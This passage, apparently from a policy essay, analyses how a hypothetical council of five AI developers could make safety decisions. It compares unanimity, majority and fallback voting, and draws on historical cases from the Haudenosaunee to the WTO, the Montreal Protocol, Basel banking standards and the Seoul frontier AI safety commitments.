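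Unanimity would be easier for SAFA at first because it would have few members. 李 reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Three members with the same 0.9 probability of agreeing would be unanimous 73% of the time. Each additional member would improve SAFA's coverage but make unanimity less likely.

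These percentages overstate how often proposals fail outright, because a proposer who needs every vote will usually weaken the proposal until it gets them. Unanimity may then produce a weak test that every member readily approves. The percentages also assume that members judge independently, and the choice of rule makes less difference when they tend to think alike. If the five share a single opinion half the time, for example because they have all read the same research, and judge independently the other half, unanimity passes 75% of proposals and the four-vote rule passes 91%.

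### One objection to stop a release, or five votes to pause

For a dangerous model, the default outcome when members disagree matters as much as the voting rule. A unanimity rule could block any release that a member objects to, or allow every release unless all members vote to pause it.

Suppose a model is dangerous and each of the council's five developers has a 0.5 probability of noticing, independently of the others. The probability that all five miss the danger is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one objection is enough to halt the release, the council stops it about 97% of the time. If all five must agree to pause, the council stops it only when all five notice, or about 3% of the time.

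A rule that lets any one developer stop a model also stops some safe models. If each of five developers independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly seeing a danger in a safe model, at least one of them does so 41% of the time, while all five do so only once in 100,000 cases. The council can also set the number of developers needed to stop a model between one and five.

| Objections needed to halt a release | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
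|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.001% |

Requiring two objections instead of one removes most of the false alarms and still catches four dangerous models in five. Whether it is better depends on the stakes. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, requiring one objection is better than requiring two only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 210 times as much harm as halting a safe one. By the same calculation, two objections are better than three if the ratio is above 23. The ratio might well exceed 210 for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would not for one that occasionally gives customers wrong refunds.

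Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a model of the sensitive rule. Before lift-off every station is asked in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch, even if the objector has persuaded nobody else. The model fits one developer's own engineers, who all want the launch to succeed, but it fits a council of competitors less well. B to E may gain customers while A's model waits, so some of their objections will have little to do with safety, and the false-alarm rate could be well above 0.1. They may also keep quiet about a real danger for fear that A will retaliate when their own models come up for review. Outside evaluators with no product to sell would be better placed to object.

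Correlated judgment weakens the sensitive rule in another way. If all five developers always reached the same conclusion, every rule in the table would halt 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the council would do no better than one developer alone. If they shared a conclusion half the time and judged independently otherwise, letting one objection halt a model would stop 73% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones. Requiring all five to agree to a halt would stop 27% and 5%. Developers that train models in similar ways and run the same benchmarks probably miss many of the same dangers, so five approvals may be only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one. Different tests, or evaluators who use different methods, would improve the council's judgment more than adding a member that misses the same dangers.

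### Voting without an outside enforcer

All these calculations assume that members do what the council decides. As planned, SAFA would have no government supervisor, so an outvoted member might refuse to comply.

Many international organisations require unanimity, although standard voting theory usually favours some kind of majority. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) attributes this difference to the theory's assumption that sovereign states will obey the result of a vote.

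In their model, set out in full in a working paper of the same title (Maggi and Morelli 2003), members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action. The action benefits every member, but only if all of them carry it out. Some members favour it because it costs them less than the benefit, while for others it costs more. Each member knows only its own cost, and none knows which side it will be on in future decisions. The members vote, and then each decides whether to act.

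Unanimity needs no enforcement in this model, because the group acts only when every member has voted yes and therefore gains by acting. A majority rule captures more of the possible gains, because it allows actions that help most members a good deal and hurt a few. But it also requires the outvoted members to act against their own interests, and they will do so only if they would lose more by ending future cooperation.

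Invented numbers for the five developers illustrate the condition. Suppose that if all five adopt a joint safety standard, each gets a benefit of 10 but bears a burden of 4 if it supports the standard or 18 if it opposes it. A supporter then gains 6 and an opponent loses 8. With three supporters and two opponents, the supporters gain 18 in total and the opponents lose 16, so a rule of three votes out of five is best if someone can enforce it. If each developer independently supports a given standard with probability 0.9, that rule yields an average of 4.62 per developer per decision, compared with 3.54 under unanimity.

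Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next decision compared with the present one. An outvoted developer obeys if

8 ≤ 4.62 × δ/(1 − δ),

where the left side is what it saves by refusing now and the right side is the value of all future decisions that it would forfeit. The condition holds when δ is about 0.63 or more. Below that, majority decisions break down, and unanimity is the best rule that members will obey.

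A compromise between the two does not help. With a rule of four votes out of five, an outvoted developer would still lose 8 by obeying, and the average gain would fall slightly, to 4.59. In the model generally, raising the required majority does not reduce the temptation to defect until the threshold reaches unanimity, where no member is outvoted. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either the majority that would be ideal with an enforcer or full unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock often favour a rule just short of unanimity because they assume that the losers comply.

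The weight δ is higher when members are patient, when they expect to stay in the organisation, and when the organisation decides often. A council that settles technical questions every month could have a high δ. A developer that expects one more generation of models to decide the race, or expects the council to collapse within a year, has a low δ. AI company leaders have talked about critical capabilities within months, which suggests that majority votes on important matters would be fragile.

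Maggi and Morelli also find that, for a range of intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is majority rule for minor questions and unanimity for sensitive ones. With δ at 0.8 in the example, future cooperation is worth about 18.5 to each developer, so an outvoted member would accept a loss of 8 on a reporting format but not a loss of 30 on a rare order to stop training. The European Union divides its decisions in roughly this way, with unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members. Naidu reports that Australia has proposed keeping the WTO's formal objection for fundamental decisions and using a lighter standard, the absence of sustained opposition, for procedural ones. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests a similar division for a global AI treaty organisation, in which governments would have a veto over basic ethical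 standards and independent working groups would develop the technical ones.

Letting one or two objectors halt a release makes it less likely that a danger is missed, but a developer that loses a great deal from the halt will not obey without an enforcer. A pause that all five developers support is more likely to hold, but they will rarely all support one. The developers can solve this problem only by changing the incentives, for instance through a law or through penalties that exceed what the halted developer would gain by going ahead.

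In the model, a majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to agree, because each expects more from future cooperation and is readier to accept an occasional defeat. Compensation also helps. If A, B and C compensated D and E for part of their losses from a decision, D and E would have less reason to defect. But A, B and C might refuse to pay, and members who support a decision might vote against it in the hope of being paid, so compensation cannot sustain a majority rule when δ is very low.

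The result that unanimity is self-enforcing is harder to apply to a slowdown. It assumes that a member that stays out of the action gets little of the benefit. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that otherwise even members in favour would be tempted to let the others act, and they set this case aside. The assumption is reasonable for a common incident-report format, because adopting it takes little effort and a developer that ignores it makes the shared records less useful to itself as well. With a pause in training, A can sincerely vote in favour, then secretly keep training while benefiting from the lower risk created by the other four pausing. A unanimous vote to pause would therefore still need some way to detect and punish defection, unless its supporters gave up very little by pausing.

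Real developers also differ in strength, whereas the members in the model start out alike. Maggi and Morelli expect, but do not prove, that when some members have less to lose from a break-up, the best workable rule may give only those members a veto. That would support A's 40 votes in the earlier example, but only because A would otherwise leave. The developer most able to endanger the others would then be the hardest to restrain by vote.

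An organisation may be able to relax its decision rule over time. In the model, the arrival of possible new members can make cooperation more valuable, so a body that starts with unanimity can later sustain a majority rule, but it never needs to move the other way. The European Union and the International Organization for Standardization have both moved from unanimity towards majorities. The change can be difficult if the founders have not provided for it, as in the WTO. A two-thirds majority there can submit an amendment of the consensus rule to the members, but according to Naidu it takes effect only when every member has accepted it. If A to E start with unanimity, they would do well to write into the founding agreement which decisions will later pass to a majority and when, because afterwards any one of them could block the change.

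## What happens when consensus fails

Suppose the council of A to E decides by consensus and requires testing for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers then learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, so A proposes lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. C objects because it is about to release a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the old threshold stays.

### Concessions, weak rules and outdated rules

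C might object even if it doesn't mind the tests much, in order to get something else, such as payment from the others for its testing. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) describes bargains of this kind in West Germany, where the federal government needed the consent of the *Länder*, the German states, for many of its programmes. The *Länder* seldom refused outright, but the government often had to give them money or powers in return for their support. The federal share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, although the federal government's responsibilities did not shrink.

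A could instead weaken its proposal to 6 × 10²⁵, which would get C's agreement but leave C's model untested. This failure is easy to miss because the council has still made a decision. In November 2026 the members of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons discussed whether to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no clear content or legal status.

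C could also hold out while the old rule goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when the council set its threshold will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The threshold will then exempt models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover, even if every developer follows the rule.

### The joint-decision trap

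Scharpf wanted to explain why the European Community of the 1980s neither advanced nor fell apart, a state he called "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". He starts from the conditions that central decisions depend directly on the consent of the member governments and that this consent has to be unanimous or nearly so.

The two conditions do little harm when members first make an agreement. If the talks fail, each member carries on alone, so nobody signs without expecting to gain. Once the agreement is in force, failed talks leave the existing policy in place for as long as a single member prefers it to the alternative, however badly it fits new circumstances. This is a trap only if leaving the agreement is impossible or would seriously harm the member that leaves. The trap is worst when members have given up the right to act alone, because then neither the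 group nor any member can deal with a new problem.

The Community's farm policy met all these conditions. Governments had set food prices well above world levels, farmers produced more than anyone would buy, and taxpayers paid to store and dispose of the surplus. West Germany, one of the two large net contributors, had itself insisted on high prices to protect its farmers. Changing the policy needed unanimity, and countries that gained from it had no reason to agree. Even the modest changes of 1984 required both a threat that Britain would leave and the looming bankruptcy of the policy.

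Members could escape by changing the decision rule, but that also needs their consent. Scharpf observed that governments would rather accept a policy they dislike than give up their veto over future ones. He calls the arrangement a "local optimum" for the members that have the power to change it, because any small change looks worse to them.

When members trust the way they share costs and benefits, they can look for the best policy, which Scharpf calls problem solving. Without that trust, they use each policy decision to improve their own share. Scharpf expects most groups to slide towards this kind of bargaining, and five companies that compete for the same customers would probably bargain this way from the start.

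Scharpf was too pessimistic about one way out of deadlock. In 1986 the member states wanted a single market badly enough to agree unanimously to decide many questions about it by qualified majority, which meant that any of them could be outvoted. Scharpf doubted that this would change much in practice, because governments would want to preserve one another's vetoes. By the end of 1992, however, the Community had passed more than 90% of the laws it had planned for the single market.

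### The Haudenosaunee Confederacy

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, are a confederacy of nations whose homelands lie mostly in what is now New York State. The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca founded it, and the Tuscarora joined in 1722. Their constitution, the Great Law of Peace, is oral. The Walrus describes a nine-day recital of it near Montreal in 2019 and draws on a legal analysis by Kayanesenh Paul Williams, a Six Nations lawyer. In this account, clan mothers select the chiefs and can remove them, the chiefs decide by consensus, and a nation may leave the league and come back. Each nation ran its own affairs, and the Grand Council handled shared matters.

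The Haudenosaunee Grand Council had a procedure for disagreement. In the English version of the Great Law that Arthur Parker, an anthropologist of Seneca descent, published in 1916, the Mohawk and Seneca chiefs first reach a common view and then pass the question to the Oneida and Cayuga chiefs. The Onondaga chiefs, who keep the council fire, confirm the decision if the two sides agree and decide the question themselves if the two sides differ. *The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Great Binding Peace* (Arnold and Bigtree, 2025) still describes the Onondaga Nation as the Confederacy's Central Fire.

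In 1775 the Confederacy told the American rebels that it would stay out of their war with Britain. Both sides kept pressing its nations for warriors, and the nations' interests differed. The Oneida had close ties to neighbouring settlers and to a missionary who favoured the rebels, while many Mohawk had long-standing ties to the Crown. Early in 1777, while the nations were under this pressure, an epidemic killed about ninety people at Onondaga, including three leading chiefs who helped settle the Confederacy's disagreements. The Onondaga then put out the council fire.

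Most Oneida and Tuscarora then sided with the Americans, while most Mohawk, Seneca and Cayuga sided with the British. In August 1777, Haudenosaunee warriors fought on both sides at the battle of Oriskany. American troops burned Onondaga and dozens of other towns in 1779, and after the war the Haudenosaunee kept separate council fires in New York and in Canada.

This failure differs from Scharpf's trap because a nation that disagreed could go its own way instead of being stuck with the Grand Council's old policy. Consensus prevented other nations from making the Oneida fight for Britain, but it could not keep the nations together. A majority vote would hardly have done better, since the Confederacy could not make the Oneida obey it and would not have wanted to use force among its own people. The Confederacy survived the split, perhaps partly because a nation that left had a standing invitation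 to return.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, try to keep weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from those who would misuse them. The 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, agree by consensus on a list of goods to control. Each member then decides for itself which exports to license, and may control goods that are not on the list.

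After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list fell behind technology. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The other members could not remove Russia because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need the consent of all 42 members, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

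SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, found that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had trouble agreeing on chairs, joint statements and new categories of goods but still made small updates. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors. Members could still agree where no important interest was at stake, much as one would expect when the least willing member sets the limit.

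Other members went ahead on their own. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy and others added their own controls on advanced semiconductors or quantum computers. In September 2024 the United States waived its licence requirement for certain exports to countries with equivalent controls, and eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. The waiver gave governments a reason to match American rules without a vote.

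The European Union found this harder. Its law tied the common EU list largely to decisions of Wassenaar and similar bodies, so its members began to write national lists instead. But goods move freely within the Union, so an exporter could ship a controlled machine to a member state with a weaker list and send it abroad from there. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission added these to the binding EU list through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the update covered risks that EU members recognised but on which the international bodies could not agree unanimously. The Commission did the same in September 2026. The additions included some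 advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

Members could act in smaller groups because they had kept their national licensing powers. Scharpf's first two conditions held, but the most damaging one, that members lose the power to act alone, applied only to the common EU list. The workaround still took about three years, and exporters had to follow several national lists in the meantime. Its reach is also uncertain. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar controls without being members, and they may be less willing to copy a list that only Western allies have agreed on.

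### The World Trade Organization

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's report, because adopting it required consensus. The founders of the WTO reversed the rule, so members now adopt a panel's report unless one of the parties appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Adoption is almost automatic, since a winner is unlikely to reject a report in its favor.

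WTO members kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointing and reappointing judges to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. Other WTO decisions can go to a vote if consensus fails, but the dispute rules exclude this for appointments. The United States complained that the judges were missing deadlines and creating obligations that members had never accepted, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. As terms ran out, the number of judges fell, and in December 2019 only one was left.

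The block on appointments also lets a losing country get around the reversed rule for reports. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the country can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there for good. Indonesia did this in December 2022, days after a panel upheld the European Union's complaint about Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

It is debatable whether the American veto was an attempt to extract concessions. The United States had real complaints about the judges, but other members struggled to learn what changes would satisfy it. About 130 members have backed a proposal to start filling the vacancies, but one objection has blocked it each time.

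In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, using a clause already in the WTO's rules. More than fifty members, counting the EU's states, have since joined. The agreement restores appeals between them, but the United States and Indonesia have not joined, so it could not help the EU with its nickel case against Indonesia.

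### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to reduce their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its drafters expected the science to change and separated two kinds of decision. An *adjustment* tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. An *amendment* adds something new, such as another chemical, and binds only the states that ratify it.

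Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and the proposal must be based on a scientific assessment. Members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after members are notified, and it binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

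At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave great weight to the rich countries that used most of them. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that the treaty gives extra time to comply and a majority of the other members, so neither group can outvote the other.

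The members have used this power often. In 1995, they lowered one component of the cap on HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, from 3.1% to 2.8% of a country's 1989 consumption of older chemicals (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* gives the new wording). But they have agreed on adjustments without resorting to the vote. One reason may be that a member that knows it can be outvoted does better to bargain for a small change than to refuse everything. Scharpf makes the same point about democracies, where stubborn minorities have to reckon with a majority decision. The ozone case was easier than most, though, since industry found substitutes fairly quickly and rich countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones.

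Amendments were slower when members disagreed. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. India and several Gulf states were among those that resisted, and the members did not agree until 2016. They could have voted, but a vote would have achieved little because the countries whose participation mattered could have declined to ratify the amendment.

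### Getting past C's objection

A to E could put a time limit on their talks. Giving C sixty days to settle its objection would stop it from stalling indefinitely, but would achieve little unless members also agree in advance what happens on day 61. If the old threshold continues, C only has to wait. The founders could instead let the threshold expire every two years and replace it with a strict one of 10²⁴ whenever members fail to agree. C would then have good reason to bargain. So would E, if it also trains smaller models. A might not, because a rich developer can easily afford the tests and could block every compromise until the strict threshold takes effect. C would have consented to the deadline and the default when it joined, though not to the threshold it ends up with.

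A fallback vote binds C more directly. Two-thirds of five members means four votes, so A, B, D and E could lower the threshold without C, and far more proposals would pass under such a rule than under unanimity. The ozone treaty's double majority works because its groups contain dozens of countries, but copying it needs care in a group this small. If A and B are the large developers and C, D and E the small ones, a majority of the large group means both of its members, so A and B would each have a veto and C would not. The council would do better to require four votes without dividing the members. C would then lose its right to refuse, although it may not comply without an enforcer.

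Under reversed consensus, an expert panel, rather than the five developers, would propose a threshold, which would apply unless all five rejected it. C could block the threshold only by persuading A, B, D and E to reject it too, and a threshold that four of the five disliked would still pass. This remedy requires the least consent from the developers and gives the panel's members great power. It suits narrow technical questions, such as whether a given model crossed the agreed threshold, better than the choice of threshold. The agreement must also protect the panel from the blocked appointments that disabled the WTO's Appellate Body. If C can veto appointments, it can empty the panel and escape its rulings. The founders could keep members in office until someone replaces them, or let an outsider fill a vacancy after a month.

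If A, B, D and E adopt the lower threshold among themselves, nobody overrides C. They don't need to change the founding agreement as long as it lets members do more than it requires. But C's model goes untested, and C can sell it while the others wait for their results. Some of the four may drop out because of this, so they might agree to start only once enough others have joined. Following the example of the American licence waiver, the four could try to draw C in by accepting each other's test results, sharing the cost of the equipment and offering both to C if it adopts their threshold. That may be enough when the tests are cheap, but probably not when C stands to gain a large market by skipping them.

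A fallback vote with limits set in advance, as in the ozone treaty, looks best for a threshold that needs regular revision. The founding agreement could allow four votes to lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten in any two years, after sixty days of talks and on the basis of a published technical assessment. A larger change, or a new power such as stopping a training run, would still need everyone's consent. C would know when it joined how much the others could impose on it. It might prefer this to a veto, because B also couldn't block a threshold that C wanted. The members could also let C opt out of a particular rule, though opting out of a testing threshold would defeat much of the threshold's purpose.

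### From nations to companies

Leaving is easier for a company than for a state. Scharpf's theory does not cover associations that members can easily leave, and a developer could probably leave a voluntary council with a few months' notice. A new council like SAFA would therefore be more likely to break up, as the Haudenosaunee did, than to keep a bad rule for decades. That could change if hospitals, insurers or governments begin to ask for the council's certificate. A developer that left would then lose customers, and an outdated threshold could last as long as Europe's farm prices did.

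Scharpf was unsure how far his theory applies to business. He thought it might cover partnerships and joint ventures, but not business consortia whose members have complementary interests and low costs. He doubted that it covers cartels, because their members expect only self-interest from one another and so are not failing at a common purpose. An agreement among developers could have features of each. A shared format for incident reports resembles a consortium, because every developer gains and spends little. A testing threshold that delays C's product but not A's is different, because it strongly involves the tension Scharpf describes between a common goal and private gain.

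Companies, unlike sovereign states, are also subject to a government. No one could order Russia to accept new export controls, but Congress could set a testing threshold for C by law. If C saw such a law as a credible prospect, it would gain less by refusing, much as it does when there is a fallback vote. The effect disappears if C expects Congress to do nothing or to write a weaker rule than the council would.

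There is also less reason to protect a company's consent for its own sake than a nation's. A Haudenosaunee chief who refuses a decision speaks for a nation, and the clan mothers who chose him can remove him, whereas C's chief executive answers mainly to investors. Overriding C limits its commercial freedom but does not deny a people their say, so a veto for each developer has to be justified on practical grounds, such as what C knows about its own models and whether it would leave the agreement without a veto.

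## How an agreement preserves members' autonomy

C is more likely to join the council, and less likely to block its decisions, if the agreement leaves C the freedom to make some choices itself. Drafters can do this in several ways. Each fixes one thing and leaves another to the members, and a member that wants to escape a duty will look for a way to do so in the part left open.

### Six ways to leave room

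A *common minimum* might require every developer to test a new model for at least four weeks and let any developer test for longer. Members can abuse it by agreeing on a minimum that all of them already meet. The minimum can also become a maximum in practice if a developer that harms someone can defend itself by saying it met the industry standard.

The agreement can instead set a *common goal* and let members choose the means, as EU directives do for member states. The five might agree that no model should give a beginner real help in making a pathogen. Developer A could then remove dangerous material from its training data, while B restricts who may use its model. This draws on each developer's local knowledge, but it tempts each one to use its own tests to judge whether it has reached the goal.

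An *opt-out* releases a member from one duty and leaves the rest in force. A *reservation* does much the same for a state when it joins a treaty. A member can abuse an opt-out by using it to escape the one duty that would have changed its behaviour. Treaty law forbids reservations that defeat the treaty's purpose, and it generally frees the other parties from the same duty towards the state that made the reservation. If E refuses to share incident reports, A to D can keep theirs from E, which is a real penalty. This remedy is useless against a developer that opts out of a pause, because the others can retaliate only by ending the pause themselves.

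Under *comply or explain*, which Britain has long used for the boards of listed companies, a member follows the rule or publishes its reasons for departing from it. D could release a model after two weeks of tests and explain that the model hardly differs from the last one. That explanation may be true, but D could also publish a stock phrase. This approach works only if readers can recognise a bad reason and act on it. Investors can sell their shares and the hospital can change supplier, but a stranger whom D's model might harm has neither option.

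Under *mutual recognition*, a developer has its model tested once, by any approved laboratory, and every other member must accept the result. As with auditors, developers will favour lenient laboratories unless outsiders can compare and check results. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, calls for safety evaluations that produce results outsiders can compare and check. The report also finds that most of the 24 countries it assessed are weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions, so mutual recognition between states seems unlikely soon.

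A right to *withdraw with notice* lets a member leave the agreement altogether, but the member's duties continue until the notice period ends. A member can threaten to leave in order to extract concessions, or leave just before a burdensome duty begins. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in January 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

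### The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision

Bank regulators have combined several of these devices since 1974. Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions meet in the Basel Committee to agree how much capital banks need, meaning owners' money that can absorb losses. Under the committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus and the decisions have no legal force. Each member promises to write the standards into its own law by an agreed date, may set stricter ones, and must let the others review the result.

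The standards also limit the free choice of means. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a lower estimate saves the bank money. The "output floor" therefore stops a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. The council of A to E could similarly accept A's own estimate of how much its AI model helps attackers, unless that estimate is far below the result of a common test.

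For almost four decades the Basel Committee left implementation of its standards to its members. Peer reviews began in 2012, and *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024) traces them to doubts about banks' reported capital after the 2008 crisis. Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee. Some members resisted the reviews because a standard did not suit their banks or because they found the grading mechanical.

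A review under the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) takes about a year. The jurisdiction first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the standard line by line, a separate team checks their draft report, and the Committee approves and publishes the final version. The jurisdiction sees its preliminary grade a few weeks before the deadline for changing its rules, so it can still earn a better one.

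That seems to work well for small faults. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020) reports that reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations in the first round of reviews of capital rules, and that members corrected most of them before the reviews ended. The Committee rated fifteen jurisdictions compliant and three largely compliant. It reviewed the other nine, all members of the European Union at the time, as one and rated them materially non-compliant, the second-lowest of four grades.

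The EU had fewer faults than this suggests, but they mattered. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) found eight of the EU's 14 components fully compliant and four largely compliant. The worst grade went to an exemption that let banks avoid a capital charge on certain derivatives. The committee's *RCAP* report on the United States gave it a better overall grade, largely compliant, but found two of 13 components materially non-compliant. The reviewers could publish these grades but not compel anyone to act on them, and the EU's grade still stood in 2020. Publicity probably does more to correct oversights than to change a government's deliberate departures from the rules.

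Reviewers who compare rules line by line can also mark down a member for being strict. American regulators were expected to require 100% of the standard figure where other countries required 72.5%, and the ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American banks' lobby, complained that technical differences could still earn the regulators a bad grade. The Committee's handbook partly addresses this by instructing reviewers to put substance before form and to weigh how much each deviation matters. More seriously, the reviews cover only written rules. They leave out matters the standards leave to national discretion, and they do not examine how well supervisors enforce the rules.

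Members have also used their freedom over timing to wait for one another. The last part of Basel III, the current standards, was due in January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2026, three quarters of the jurisdictions had published their rules, but only 47% had put all of them into effect. The rules on trading risk applied in little more than 40%. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that in June the European Commission announced it would delay those rules until the end of 2029 to see what the United States and Britain would do. The commissioner responsible said that European banks had to compete on equal terms. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes how American regulators had withdrawn their 2023 plan in March and proposed another.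 The Committee does not expect to publish its reviews of the EU's and the United States' rules on risk-weighted assets until 2029.

Large international banks nevertheless almost doubled their best-quality capital between 2011 and 2019. The crisis had given investors and national regulators their own reasons to demand more capital, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the common standard.

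A to E would find peer review harder than bank regulators do. A member of the Basel Committee writes rules for banks, whereas A would write rules for itself. Unless the council used outsiders, A's reviewers would also work for its competitors and would see plans that A wants to hide from those companies.

### What the developers promised in Seoul

The developers already have an agreement that leaves nearly every decision to its members. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, but each chose its own thresholds. According to the UK Government, in the extreme case leading companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

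Twelve of the 20 developers had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The other three frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, lacked capability thresholds, which were the main subject of the commitments.

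The thresholds have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or might have crossed a threshold. But the same model can cross one company's threshold and not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of the three largest developers in July 2026. The table gives their thresholds for cyberattacks.

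| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Ability |
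| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |

Anthropic's earlier framework listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off choosing a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still runs the tests, but no result obliges it to act. The Seoul commitments did not prevent this change.

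Developers also use different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk, from low to critical.

Each company also decides for itself how to handle exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to its chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. An internal safety group advises, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. At Google DeepMind, internal councils make such decisions. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.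 This clause is understandable, since OpenAI's restraint achieves less when a rival's system already poses the same danger. But if all five developers had such a clause, a single careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a common way of measuring it, which each developer could exceed. For attacks that a model helps people to carry out, they measure the expected harm in a year:

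expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The threshold applies to the increase in harm that the model causes, adjusted for how the developer releases it. In an invented example, criminals without the model make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed and do $2 million of damage each, or $20 million in all. With the model they make 1,500 attempts and 2% succeed, doing $60 million of damage, so the model adds $40 million. If only vetted customers could use the model, the increase might be a quarter as large, $10 million. If anyone could download it, the increase might double to $80 million. Only the download would cross a $50 million threshold. A developer planning that release could choose between stronger safeguards and a more limited release, which leaves it a good deal of freedom.

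Reliable numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrations. Even their estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold. A council could still require common tests now and set the threshold later.

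### Breadth against depth

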